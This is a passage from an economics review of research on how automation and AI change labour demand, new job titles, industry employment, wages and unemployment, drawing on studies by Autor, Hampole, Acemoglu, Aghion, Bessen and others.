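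A residual also doesn't show what the new tasks were. Lin (2011), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, had already observed them more directly, using the lists of job titles that US government agencies use to classify the work people report. Lin compared successive editions of these lists to find new titles, and used official documentation to discard those that the agencies had only renamed or recoded. Lin counted the rest, such as web designer in 2000, as new work.

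The lists do not include the number of people who hold each title, and public census files report only a few hundred broad occupations. Lin therefore assumed that every title within an occupation employs the same number of people. If an occupation has 200 titles, 10 of them new, and employs 100,000 people, then 5,000 of them count as doing new work. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Lin estimated that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 did work that was not on the 1965 list. The figure was 8.2 percent in 1990 for work added since 1977, and 4.4 percent in 2000 for work added since 1990. The lower figure for 2000 does not show that new work was becoming less common, because the intervals differ and that figure comes from a different list.

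Lin found that people were more likely to do new work in cities that already had many graduates and a wide variety of industries. In 2000 the share of workers doing it was highest around Washington, San Francisco, Raleigh-Durham and Austin. So even if new work offsets displacement nationally, it may do little for a town that has lost its factory.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended the method to eight decades with the Census Bureau's index of occupations. When census coders repeatedly find a job description that fits no existing title, the bureau's managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in titles the bureau had added since 1940. The share was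 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

The 60 percent figure depends on Lin's assumption that all titles in an occupation have the same number of workers, and later evidence suggests that the figure is too high. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) counts workers directly, using people's own descriptions of their jobs in confidential Census Bureau files. It finds that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. Lin's method gives about one in three for the same workers, because it assumes that a title has its full number of workers from the day it enters the index.

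If the 60 percent were too high in the same proportion, the true figure would be about a third. The error is probably smaller, since workers have had decades to move into titles from the 1940s and 1950s. The direct count may also be somewhat low, because the researchers required a closer match before assigning anyone to a new title. A large part of today's work did not exist in its present form in 1940, but the claim that most of it did not is less certain than the 2024 estimate suggests.

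Technology did not create all of this work. Jobs such as sommelier and drama therapist arose more from rising incomes and changing tastes. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used a language model to sort the new titles and classed a little over half as linked to technology. Only about a third of the people in new work, or roughly 6 percent of all workers, held those titles. Technology may still have contributed to the rest, for instance by making households rich enough to pay for therapists, but a list of titles cannot show that.

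Demand can also create technical jobs. During the Second World War the US government paid for large manufacturing plants, some of them in counties with little industry. In 1950 the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that received these plants than in similar counties that did not. There had been no difference between the two groups in 1940. The national share in 1950 was 7.2 percent. Nearly all of the extra new work was in technology-linked titles, so government orders created some of the work that might otherwise be attributed to inventions.

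### Matching patents to occupations

Autor and colleagues linked new job titles to particular inventions by comparing the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade.

They separate augmenting from automating inventions by comparing patents with two descriptions of the same occupation. The job titles in the census index stand for what an occupation produces. A patent that resembles them counts as augmenting, because it may improve the product or widen its variety. The Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* describes workers' tasks, and a patent that resembles those counts as automating. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails is augmenting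 for beauty workers, while a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine is automating for mail handlers. The same patent can be both, as with software for storing confidential information, which is augmenting for computer scientists and automating for billing clerks.

The distinction between automation and augmentation patents is rough because it is based on wording, not on what happened when firms bought the machines. Occupations with many patents of one kind also tend to have many of the other, with a correlation of 0.63 in 1940–1980 and 0.74 in 1980–2018. The estimates therefore depend on the occupations where the two differ, such as cabinetmakers, who faced mostly automation after 1980, and industrial engineers, who faced mostly augmentation.

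Even so, the two kinds of patent have different effects. An occupation with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles once Autor and colleagues controlled for augmenting patents. Employment and the wage bill grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation.

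Booming occupations may attract inventors, which would produce a similar pattern even if technology had no effect on jobs. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict the later flow of inventions, reasoning that nobody could have timed those breakthroughs to match a hiring boom twenty years later. The results held, and they also suggest that automation has reduced labour demand more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation has not raised it more strongly. This agrees with the residual estimates, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle the point.

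A new job title doesn't necessarily mean an additional job. In the 1900 census Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and in 1910 as inventor of aeroplanes. They had moved into new work without changing the number of people employed. To count additional jobs, researchers would need to know what people with new titles would otherwise have done, and many of them would have had an older job. Researchers can also count the kinds of work that appeared but not the kinds that vanished, because the Census Bureau rarely deletes old titles.

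The employment results have a similar limit because they compare one occupation with another. If augmentation draws 1,000 people from retail to engineering, engineering grows relative to retail and the estimate is positive, but total employment does not change.

New work also often goes to different people than those who lost the old work. According to Autor and colleagues, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work in 2011–2023 than high school graduates of similar age in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 were more likely to do it than older ones. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid services.

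### Two centuries of inventions and the forecast for AI

The patent record goes back further than the census index of titles. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use it to follow the effects of inventions since the nineteenth century. They had a language model describe the tasks in each occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how close each task was to the patents of the time. The model may have relied on later accounts to describe jobs in the early decades, so the measures for those decades are less certain.

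Liu and colleagues separate how much of an occupation technology affects from how unevenly the effect falls across its tasks, using a model that Hampole and colleagues (2025) had applied to AI and labour demand in the 2010s. Automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything a telephone operator did. When a city adopted it, local employment of operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite. By contrast, a tool that files expense reports takes over a small part of an academic's work and frees time for the rest.

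Liu and colleagues find this contrast across the whole record, with the exception of the decades from 1880 to 1920, which they attribute to changes in how the census defined occupations. Occupations with higher average exposure had slower employment growth. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those where it fell on only a few tasks grew faster. Using industry records that begin in 1910, they also find that when inventions relevant to an industry became more frequent, employment rose across that industry's occupations.

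The type of task mattered too. Inventions close to manual tasks went along with falling employment throughout. Inventions close to cognitive tasks went along with rising employment until about the 1960s and falling employment afterwards, as computers began to replace mental work that earlier machines had supported. Inventions close to tasks that involve dealing with other people had no systematic link with employment. Over the twentieth century, technology shifted demand towards occupations with more education, higher pay and more women.

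Liu and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse this. In their calibrated model, it favours occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. This follows from the assumption that AI will mainly automate cognitive tasks that need little prior experience, much as earlier machines automated manual ones. Clerical and professional occupations contain many such tasks, and building trades contain few. The forecast would change if AI also took over work that needs long experience, or if AI-controlled machines became good at manual work. It also covers only the relative demand for different occupations, so plumbers could gain on accountants while employment in both fell.

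### If machines can also do the new tasks

The task model defines new tasks as ones that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that machines have the advantage in some new tasks, such as automated detection, but set these aside. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues say that automation may well create new tasks for machines, but that they cannot measure them. Leaving these tasks out mattered little for most of the period the paper covers, since a machine built for one task could seldom do a new one. AI systems can take on many tasks without being redesigned, so machines may do more of the new tasks from the start.

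The residual method would mislabel such tasks. If an industry with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 launches a new service worth 10 that AI provides entirely, the wage bill stays at 60 but the labour share falls from 60 to 54.5 percent. Apart from any change in prices, the method would record a productivity effect of +9.5 percent and displacement of −9.5 percent. The total of zero is correct, because labour demand has not changed. But the method would wrongly treat the new service as work that machines had taken over from people, when no person had ever done it.

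Counts of job titles would miss the service because the Census Bureau asks people about their jobs and does not ask firms what their software does. The index is also updated slowly. The latest edition Autor and colleagues could use is from 2018, and the residual estimates stop in 2017, so both sources end before the spread of generative AI.

New work kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but fell behind over the next thirty years. Wages offer a possible clue to how AI might affect new work. In 2011–2023, people in titles introduced since 2000 earned about 4.7 percent more than similar workers in titles that existed in 1970. The gap was about 1.6 percent for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and it had disappeared for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the most likely reason is that new work needs skills that few people have at first, and that the advantage fades as others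 learn them. If AI systems can learn the same skills, the advantage could fade sooner, and some kinds of new work might never employ enough people for the Census Bureau to give them a title.

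## Effects on other tasks, firms and industries

A technology also changes demand for work that it does not automate. When the hypothetical household goods firm automated its customer support, its prices fell, a rival lost customers, and households had more money to spend at restaurants. Economists have estimated each kind of effect, but usually in separate studies with different data. Estimates of the most direct effects rest on detailed comparisons of jobs and firms, while estimates of less direct effects cover more of the economy but depend on more assumptions.

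### Shifting effort within an occupation

When software takes over part of a job, the worker has more time for the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) examines when this protects employment. It covers the AI that listed US companies adopted between 2014 and 2023, nearly all of which predates generative AI.

In their model, an occupation consists of several tasks, and software can replace labour in each of them. The effect of new software on a firm's demand for the occupation depends on two things. The first is the average exposure of the occupation's tasks, weighted by their importance to the job, and the second is the concentration of exposure, measured as the variance across those tasks.

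Suppose two jobs each have four equally important tasks. In the first, AI improves the software for every task by 0.2. In the second, it improves the software for only one task, by 0.8. Average exposure is 0.2 in both jobs, but concentration is zero in the first and 0.12 in the second. A worker in the second job can spend the time saved on the three tasks that still need a person, while a worker in the first has no unexposed task to move to.

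The model gives the change in employment in an occupation at a firm as approximately

−*a* × average exposure + *b* × concentration + effect of the firm's growth + economy-wide effect

The sign of *a* depends on which of two opposing responses is stronger. When software gets cheaper, a firm needs fewer accountants for a given amount of accounting. But accounting also becomes cheaper relative to the firm's other work, so the firm may want more of it. If firms can replace labour with software more easily than they can replace one occupation's work with another's, *a* is positive and average exposure lowers employment. In the model, *b* is always positive.

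To measure exposure, Hampole and colleagues use some 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts linked to listed firms. They identify employees who build or adapt AI systems for their employer, and use a language model to extract what the systems do from those employees' job descriptions. One JPMorgan employee, for example, described models that forecast risk and fraud in car, card and home lending. This gives about a million uses of AI, which they compare with descriptions of roughly 20,000 tasks in the US Labor Department's occupational database. A task counts as exposed to a use of AI if the similarity between their descriptions is in the top 5 percent of all pairs.

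Under this method, an occupation's exposure can differ between employers. At JPMorgan, AI for fraud detection and forecasting came closest to the work of accountants, auditors and other financial specialists. At Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains came closest to the work of purchasing managers and buyers.

Hampole and colleagues check the firms' later job adverts, because similar wording does not prove that the software replaces the worker. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the skills connected with it became about 2 percent less common in adverts over the next five years, compared with other tasks in the same job at the same firm. This supports treating the AI as a substitute for labour in those tasks, though the shift is small.

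Firms that choose to adopt AI differ in other ways from those that do not, so Hampole and colleagues use an instrument, a variable that changes AI adoption but should have no other connection with employment. Their instrument is based on the universities where each firm used to recruit. Between 2005 and 2009, for example, the bank State Street hired mostly from universities in Massachusetts and the rest of New England, while its competitor BNY Mellon hired mostly from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that already recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply. The researchers use the AI applications of all other firms to predict which occupations the AI would affect.

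The instrument works only if old recruiting habits had no other influence on growth after 2014. A firm that recruits from leading universities might also have better managers. When Hampole and colleagues drop the 50 universities with the most graduates working in AI, the 50 largest employers of AI workers and the high-tech industries, the estimates shrink a little but remain statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper used a different instrument, the firms from which each company usually hired its workers, and found nearly the same results.

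In Hampole and colleagues' preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure lowers an occupation's employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent over five years, while an equal rise in concentration raises it by about 7.5 percent. The first figure is better supported. Without the instrument, average exposure lowers employment by 6 to 9 percent, and concentration raises it by less than 2 percent. They attribute the difference between the estimates with and without the instrument to errors in measuring exposure, which would hide part of the true effect. That is plausible for firms with only a few AI applications, but the size of the offset still depends heavily on the instrument.

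Occupations with higher average exposure to AI usually also have that exposure concentrated in fewer tasks, which gives many of the most affected occupations some protection. Sales managers and telemarketers, for example, had similar average exposure to AI that automates dealings with customers, but the model predicts smaller losses for sales managers because their exposure fell on fewer tasks.

Firm growth is another offset to displacement. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI adoption increased a firm's revenue growth by 9.7 percentage points over five years and its employment growth by 6.8 points. This is the productivity effect within a single firm, and it raises demand even for occupations highly exposed to AI.

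The offsets almost cancel the losses across most of the pay scale. Average exposure alone would have cut the share of employment in the best-paid jobs by about 7 percent over five years. With the other two effects included, that share rises by about 3 percent, because the best-paid jobs are common in firms that adopt AI and their exposure is concentrated in fewer tasks. Business and financial occupations still lost 2.2 percent, while legal occupations gained 7.6 percent. AI could do very little of the work in food preparation and serving, but these occupations lost 4.6 percent because restaurants and caterers seldom adopted AI and so grew more slowly than firms that did.

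The food workers' loss is only relative to other occupations. The calculation forces the gains and losses to sum to zero, so it leaves out any effect common to all occupations, which Hampole and colleagues call the "missing intercept". Their abstract describes the overall employment effects as modest, meaning that AI moved few jobs between occupations, but a reader could easily take this to mean that AI had little effect on total employment.

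### How much more customers buy

Whether a whole industry gains or loses jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If machines reduce the labour needed for each unit by a fifth, the industry needs a fifth fewer workers to make the same amount. But if the price also falls, sales rise, and the industry needs workers to make the extra units. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by about 1 percent.

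If labour per unit falls by 20 percent and the price falls with it by the same percentage, sales change by a factor of 0.8 to the power of minus the price elasticity of demand. Employment changes by 0.8 times that factor.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same machine destroys jobs in one industry and creates them in another, and nothing about the machine itself differs between the two cases.

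The break-even elasticity of 1 holds only if the price falls by the same proportion as labour per unit. But a producer also pays for materials, energy and buildings. If wages make up 60 percent of costs and the other costs per unit stay the same, a 20 percent saving in labour lowers the price by only 12 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the industry then loses 9 percent of its jobs, and it needs an elasticity of about 1.75 to keep them all. If the owners keep part of the saving as profit, the price falls less and the required elasticity is even higher.

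Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, applies this reasoning to two centuries of American industry. He finds that employment in textiles, steel and cars at first grew alongside productivity, and that it did so for a century or more in manufacturing. Later, further productivity gains brought falling employment. He explains the change by a shift in demand, which was highly elastic at first and later became satiated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen adds that employment in all three industries grew strongly during many decades of very rapid productivity growth.

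In 1958 the US broadwoven textile industry employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the primary steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Imports explain some of the decline, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

Elasticity can fall over time because people run out of uses for a product. If the price of shirts halves, a household with one shirt per person will buy several more, while one with full wardrobes will buy few or none. A simple example shows how this makes employment first grow and then decline. The number of units that customers buy equals 100 minus the price, and the price always equals the hours of labour in each unit, so employment in hours equals the price multiplied by the number of units sold.

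| Price (hours per unit) | Units sold | Total hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.11 |

Productivity improves at every step, and customers' tastes stay the same. Employment grows by more than half as the price falls from 80 to 50, falls back to its starting level when the price reaches 20, and keeps falling as the price drops further.

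The market for cloth and steel also grew because the American population increased greatly in the nineteenth century and incomes rose, so the industries would have sold more even at constant prices. Part of what looks like a high elasticity could be due to this growth, unless the estimate separates it from the effect of falling prices. The industries also took some of their sales from other producers, since people who bought factory cloth had less need for cloth made at home.

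Bessen concludes that current technologies may shrink some industries and expand others, and that workers may have to make disruptive moves between them. For AI, the elasticity of demand probably varies widely between services. Lower prices for legal advice could bring in many people who now go without it, but few people would file more tax returns because an accountant charged less.

### Growth at the expense of competitors

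Demand is usually more elastic for a single firm than for its industry, because a lower price also attracts customers from competitors. Firms that automate therefore often add workers, which can hide job losses elsewhere.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, look for those losses among 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Using customs records, tax files, a government survey and the client lists of robot suppliers, they identify 598 firms that bought industrial robots. These made up 1 percent of the firms but 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Hours worked at a typical robot adopter grew by 10.9 percent more than at similar firms in the same industry and area. Adopters' value added grew by about 20 percent more, and the share that went to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points.

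Acemoglu and colleagues estimate how robot adoption affects competitors by calculating how much each firm's sales overlap with those of adopters. A firm that makes both car parts and garden tools might face an adopter in one market and none in the other. When competitors' adoption was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent.

Adding the two effects requires weighting firms by size. With those weights, an adopter's employment grows by only 3.5 percent more than that of other firms. Adopters have a fifth of all employment, so their growth adds about 0.7 percent to the industry's jobs. Losses at competitors subtract 3.9 percent, leaving a net decline of 3.2 percent.

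The standard error on the estimated decline at competitors is more than two fifths of the estimate, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 7 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues also have no instrument for adoption. A firm with a successful new product might take customers from its rivals and then buy robots to meet the orders. The adopter would grow and its rivals would shrink, but the robots would have caused neither change.

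A second French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022), reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It covers manufacturing from 1995 to 2017 and a much wider range of equipment, including conveyor systems and computer-controlled machine tools as well as robots. Its instrument is based on the foreign suppliers from which each firm already imported machines. Suppose one French firm buys from a German supplier and another from an Italian one. If the German supplier gains market share across the rest of Europe, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, which gives the firm already buying them a reason to automate that is unrelated to its own sales.

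Aghion and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in automation raised a firm's employment by about 3.7 percent. Its competitors' employment fell, as in the robot study. But across whole industries, the same increase raised employment by about 9.3 percent, or 5.9 percent when they left out firms that entered or closed. They did not find lower employment even among unskilled industrial workers.

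Foreign trade accounts for much of this result. Aghion and colleagues found that industry employment rose where import competition was above the median, and found no significant effect elsewhere. In an industry open to trade, many of the competitors that lose customers are abroad, so their job losses do not appear in French statistics.

For example, suppose a French firm automates, wins customers from its rivals and hires 100 people, while total sales in the industry stay the same. The rivals used more labour for each sale, so they cut 120 jobs in total. If every rival is French, France loses 20 jobs. If half of the cuts happen abroad, France gains 40 jobs and other countries lose 60. The worldwide loss is 20 jobs in both cases.

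In Bessen's terms, trade makes demand for the domestic industry's products more elastic. French households may not want many more car parts in total, but buyers will readily switch from foreign parts to French ones when the French price falls. Aghion and colleagues find that this switching can explain how much sales grew, whereas switching between different industries' products is too weak to do so.

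Trade does not fully explain why the two studies differ. Cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals are among the industries where robots have spread most, and all three trade heavily, so by the same logic robots should have increased French employment there. But when Acemoglu and colleagues compare industries directly, they find that employment was lower in those with more robots.

The type of machine is a more plausible explanation. Robots mostly take over tasks that people did, while ordinary industrial equipment includes many machines that improve on earlier machines or help workers produce more. In the task model, these improvements almost always raise labour demand. The studies also cover different periods, and the instrument applies only to firms that import machinery, which may respond differently from other firms. Nobody can tell from these two papers how much of the gap each difference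 explains.

*The Local Labor Market Effects of Modern Manufacturing Capital*, by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, also finds higher employment and wages in French areas that invested more. This fits their industry result, but it cannot be used to measure the losses of competitors elsewhere.

The French results change how to read the American findings on AI. Hampole and colleagues compare each firm with others in the same industry, so the 6.8 points of extra employment growth is a gap between firms that adopt more AI and firms that adopt less. The gap would be the same if adopters grew by 6.8 percent while their competitors' employment did not change, or if adopters grew by 3.4 percent and competitors shrank by 3.4 percent. In the second case, the industry would have gained no jobs if the two groups were the same size.

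### Suppliers, customers and household spending

Effects also spread to industries that neither use the technology nor compete with those that do. A trucking company that becomes more efficient lowers costs for the shops it supplies, which can then sell more and hire more. Households that pay less for goods spend the difference on other things.

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, try to add up all these effects for 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. They measure technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. An industry's employment enters the calculation of its productivity, which could create a false link between the two, so they use the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries.

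Their calculation has four parts. The first three are estimates of how an industry's employment responds to productivity in the industry itself, in the industries that supply it, and in the industries that buy from it. They measure the links between industries with tables of what each one buys from the others. The fourth part is household and other final demand, which they estimate in two steps. When a country's total value added rises by 1 percent, employment in a typical industry rises by about 0.6 percent. Retail trade makes up about 5 percent of value added, so if better technology raises its output by 10 percent, national value added rises by about 0.5 percent and employment in other industries by about 0.3 percent.

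A log point is close to 1 percent when changes are small. The estimated effects of productivity growth on total employment are:

| Channel | Log points per year | Over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| Own industry | −0.22 | −8 |
| Cheaper or better supplies | +0.35 | +13 |
| Demand from customer industries | +0.05 | +2 |
| Final demand from higher income | +0.30 | +11 |
| Net effect | +0.48 | +18 |

Productivity growth thus cut employment in the industries where it occurred but raised total employment. Telecommunications, wholesaling, finance and transport created many of the gains in other industries, because they supply services that employ large numbers of people. The same method implies that productivity growth lowered labour's share of value added by about 10 percent over the period, or some 6 percentage points, and no channel offset this loss.

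The counterfactual is a world in which no industry's productivity changed for 37 years, for any reason. Total factor productivity includes better tools, management and materials as well as automation. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that they cannot separate automation from the rest, so the +18 is not an estimate for any single technology. If other kinds of progress create more jobs than automation does, the figure for automation alone would be lower and could be negative.

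The final demand effect is the least certain. Economies grow faster when more people look for work, for instance after immigration or when more women take paid jobs. Output then rises because employment has risen, and the 0.6 percent figure would wrongly include some of this as employment responding to output. Business-cycle booms also raise both output and employment. If final demand contributed nothing, the net effect would fall from 0.48 to 0.18 log points a year. It would turn negative only if the gains from cheaper supplies were also much smaller than estimated.

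In a comment published alongside Autor and Salomons's paper, John Haltiwanger doubted that total factor productivity is a good measure of innovation. Productivity fell over the whole period in about 45 percent of the industries in the American data, and it is hard to believe that so many became technologically worse. He also argued that a new technology can take a long time to raise productivity, while firms experiment and the unsuccessful ones close, so Autor and Salomons probably miss some of the effect by looking back five years.

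Richard Rogerson made a more basic objection. He argued that the method shows only correlations, while estimating the total effect requires knowing how a productivity gain in each industry causes changes in all the others. Growing world trade, for example, probably raised productivity and changed employment at the same time. It probably also affected some countries more than others, so controls for influences common to all countries would not remove its effect.

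Autor and Salomons compare each industry's predicted contribution to employment growth with its actual contribution. Own-industry effects alone account for 34 percent of the variation between industries. Adding effects through suppliers and customers raises this to 45 percent, and adding final demand raises it to 61 percent. This suggests that the indirect effects are real, but it does not test the predicted total effect on employment, because an error that affected all industries equally would not change the comparison between them.

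Research focused more narrowly on automation has also found a net gain in employment. *Racing with or against the Machine?*, a 2016 draft by Terry Gregory, Anna Salomons and Ulrich Zierahn, examines technology that replaces routine work in Europe. According to Autor and Salomons, it found that this technology reduced middle-skill employment, but that higher demand for products and extra spending in local economies more than made up for the loss.

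Both gains depend on who receives the savings. Product demand rises only if firms pass on their lower costs as lower prices, and local spending rises only if the people who benefit spend their money nearby. In the invented example, restaurants and shops hired 45 people because households saved money on household goods. If the firm had kept its prices unchanged and paid the savings to owners abroad, most of those jobs would have appeared in another country, and the firm would have had little reason to hire 60 people in its warehouses.

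### Building the technology itself

Machinery also creates work for the people who make it, which compensation theorists put first among the ways that it creates work. For AI, this means building data centres and power connections, making chips, and writing and maintaining the software. The Goldman Sachs estimate of net job losses does not fully count the data centre work.

These jobs are difficult to compare with the jobs that AI displaces because most of them last only as long as construction. A data centre might need 1,500 people for two years to build it and 100 to run it. If companies started ten a year for five years, then in the fifth year 20 sites would be under construction and 30 would be finished, which makes 30,000 building jobs and 3,000 permanent ones. If companies then started no more, two years later there would be 5,000 permanent jobs and no building jobs. Construction employment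 depends on how fast companies are adding capacity, whereas the displacement of support staff lasts as long as firms use the AI that replaced them.

Chips and equipment wear out and become obsolete, so some of the work of making them would continue, though much of it may be in other countries. A data centre in one country may contain chips from a second, made with machinery from a third, and the first country's employment count would include only the jobs located there.

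Gross construction employment also overstates the gain, because electricians and pipefitters who build data centres might otherwise have built houses or factories. If a site employs 1,500 people and 1,000 of them would have had other building work, the data centre has added 500 jobs. In a recession the figure could be close to 1,500. When skilled workers are scarce, the data centre may mainly raise electricians' pay and slow other projects, with little change in total employment.

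### What each level leaves out

| Unit of study | Comparison | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation in a firm | More and less exposed jobs | Effects that reach all jobs equally, and losses at rival firms |
| Firm | Adopters and non-adopters | Rivals' losses, unless the study measures them separately |
| Industry | Employment before and after, or across industries | Suppliers, customers, household spending and foreign competitors |
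| Many industries together | Faster and slower productivity growth | Which technology caused the growth, and whether the links between industries are causal |

Combining results from different levels does not fill the gaps in the evidence, because the results can overlap. Autor and Salomons' own-industry estimate already includes both the growth of successful firms and the decline of their competitors, so adding the firm growth that Hampole and colleagues find would count some jobs twice.

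The job gains through supplier links and final demand cannot simply be added to the 3.2 percent employment loss that Acemoglu and colleagues find for French robots. Those gains are estimates for an average productivity improvement, whatever its source. A so-so technology, which replaces workers but raises productivity only a little, would create far fewer jobs in other industries.

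## How changes in labour demand become changes in wages or jobs

The effects described so far change labour demand, the number of workers employers want at a given wage. If that number falls, wages can fall too, and lower wages lead employers to keep some workers they would otherwise have let go. Employment therefore usually falls by less than labour demand.

How the fall divides between pay and jobs depends on how strongly each side of the market responds to pay. The elasticity of labour demand is the percentage rise in hiring when the wage falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage fall in the number of people who want to work. Suppose a technology makes employers want 4 percent fewer workers at the current wage, demand has an elasticity of 1 and supply an elasticity of 0.5. If the wage falls by 2.7 percent, employers want 2.7 percent more workers than they would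 have at the old wage, so they are only 1.3 percent below their original number. At the lower wage, 1.3 percent of workers no longer want a job. The two numbers match, so the market settles there:

change in wage = −(fall in demand) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

change in employment = supply elasticity × change in wage

If a minimum wage, a union contract or employers' reluctance to cut pay keeps wages from falling at all, the whole 4 percent becomes lost jobs.

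| | Wage | Employment | People without work who want it at that wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works whatever the wage | −4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Supply elasticity 0.5, wage free to fall | −2.7% | −1.3% | 0 |
| Supply elasticity 0.5, wage can fall by only 1% | −1.0% | −3.0% | 2.5% |
| Wage cannot fall | 0 | −4.0% | 4.0% |

The wage bill falls by 4 percent in every row, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be enough to work out how many jobs had gone. The unemployment rate can also mislead, since the 1.3 percent who stop working because the pay is too low are not looking for jobs and so are not officially counted as unemployed.

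Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, but a pay freeze in a year when prices rise by 2.7 percent lowers the real wage by about as much as the example requires. Real wages therefore adjust slowly when inflation is low, and the first year after a new technology arrives may resemble the bottom row of the table more than later years do.

The same fall in demand also reduces employment more, and wages less, in a single occupation than in a whole country. Accountants can leave accounting much more easily than the population can leave work, so the supply of labour to one occupation is more elastic. With a supply elasticity of 3, a 4 percent fall in demand cuts employment by 3 percent and wages by 1 percent.

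### Models that fix total employment in advance

Many economic models use the assumptions in the top row of the table, with a fixed amount of labour and a wage that adjusts until employers hire all of it. Total employment in these models is the same with or without the technology, so a result of no net job loss follows from the assumptions. Their real findings concern wages, the mix of occupations and the distribution of income.

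Several of the best-known models of AI assume a fixed supply of labour. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can), give a representative household one unit of labour, which it supplies in full every period at whatever wage the market offers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes a fixed quantity of each human skill. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers move between occupations but state that their model has no unemployment and that the average employment change is zero "by construction".

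The usual defence of the assumption is that over several decades employment has roughly followed the number of people who want to work, even as output per worker rose many times over. This defence is reasonable when technology raises wages, but much weaker when the model predicts a large fall in them. If a model predicts that the market wage for some kind of work will drop from $25 an hour to $6 in a country with a minimum wage of $12, workers would in practice lose jobs rather than take the predicted pay cut. Even without a legal minimum, many people would refuse a job at $6 because of travel and childcare costs and the loss of benefits.

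### Spending, interest rates and finding another job

Whether displaced workers find jobs depends partly on total spending. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units and customers spend just enough to buy them. A new technology then lets 100 workers make 105 units. If spending stays the same and prices do not fall, firms need only about 95 workers. Everyone keeps a job only if customers buy 5 percent more. The productivity effect is based on the assumption that they will, because the gains reach somebody as lower prices, higher pay or profit. Spending can still fall short if the gains go mainly to people who save them and few firms want to borrow those savings to invest.

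Central banks usually respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages firms and households to borrow and spend. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, doubts that this would work against unemployment caused by AI. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) reports her reasoning that output could be growing strongly while unemployment rises, so lower rates would push up inflation. Suppose data centre builders want electricians, but the unemployed are former customer support staff. Extra spending would then raise electricians' pay and building costs, and do little for the support staff. The Standard's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes* reports that Cook also expects that some people may leave the labour force.

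Federal Reserve staff have drawn up scenarios in which employment can change. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, stressed in November 2026 that they are illustrations, not forecasts. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) describes three of them. In one, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is faster, but automation replaces enough jobs to push unemployment above its full-employment level. In the third, AI disappoints after heavy investment, share prices fall, and unemployment rises more sharply because the economy slows. Jobs would disappear in this last scenario even if AI replaced no workers, but the loss would still be an effect of AI, because the investment boom would not have happened without it.

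Displaced workers also have to find the new jobs and be able to do them. Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly they find others:

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

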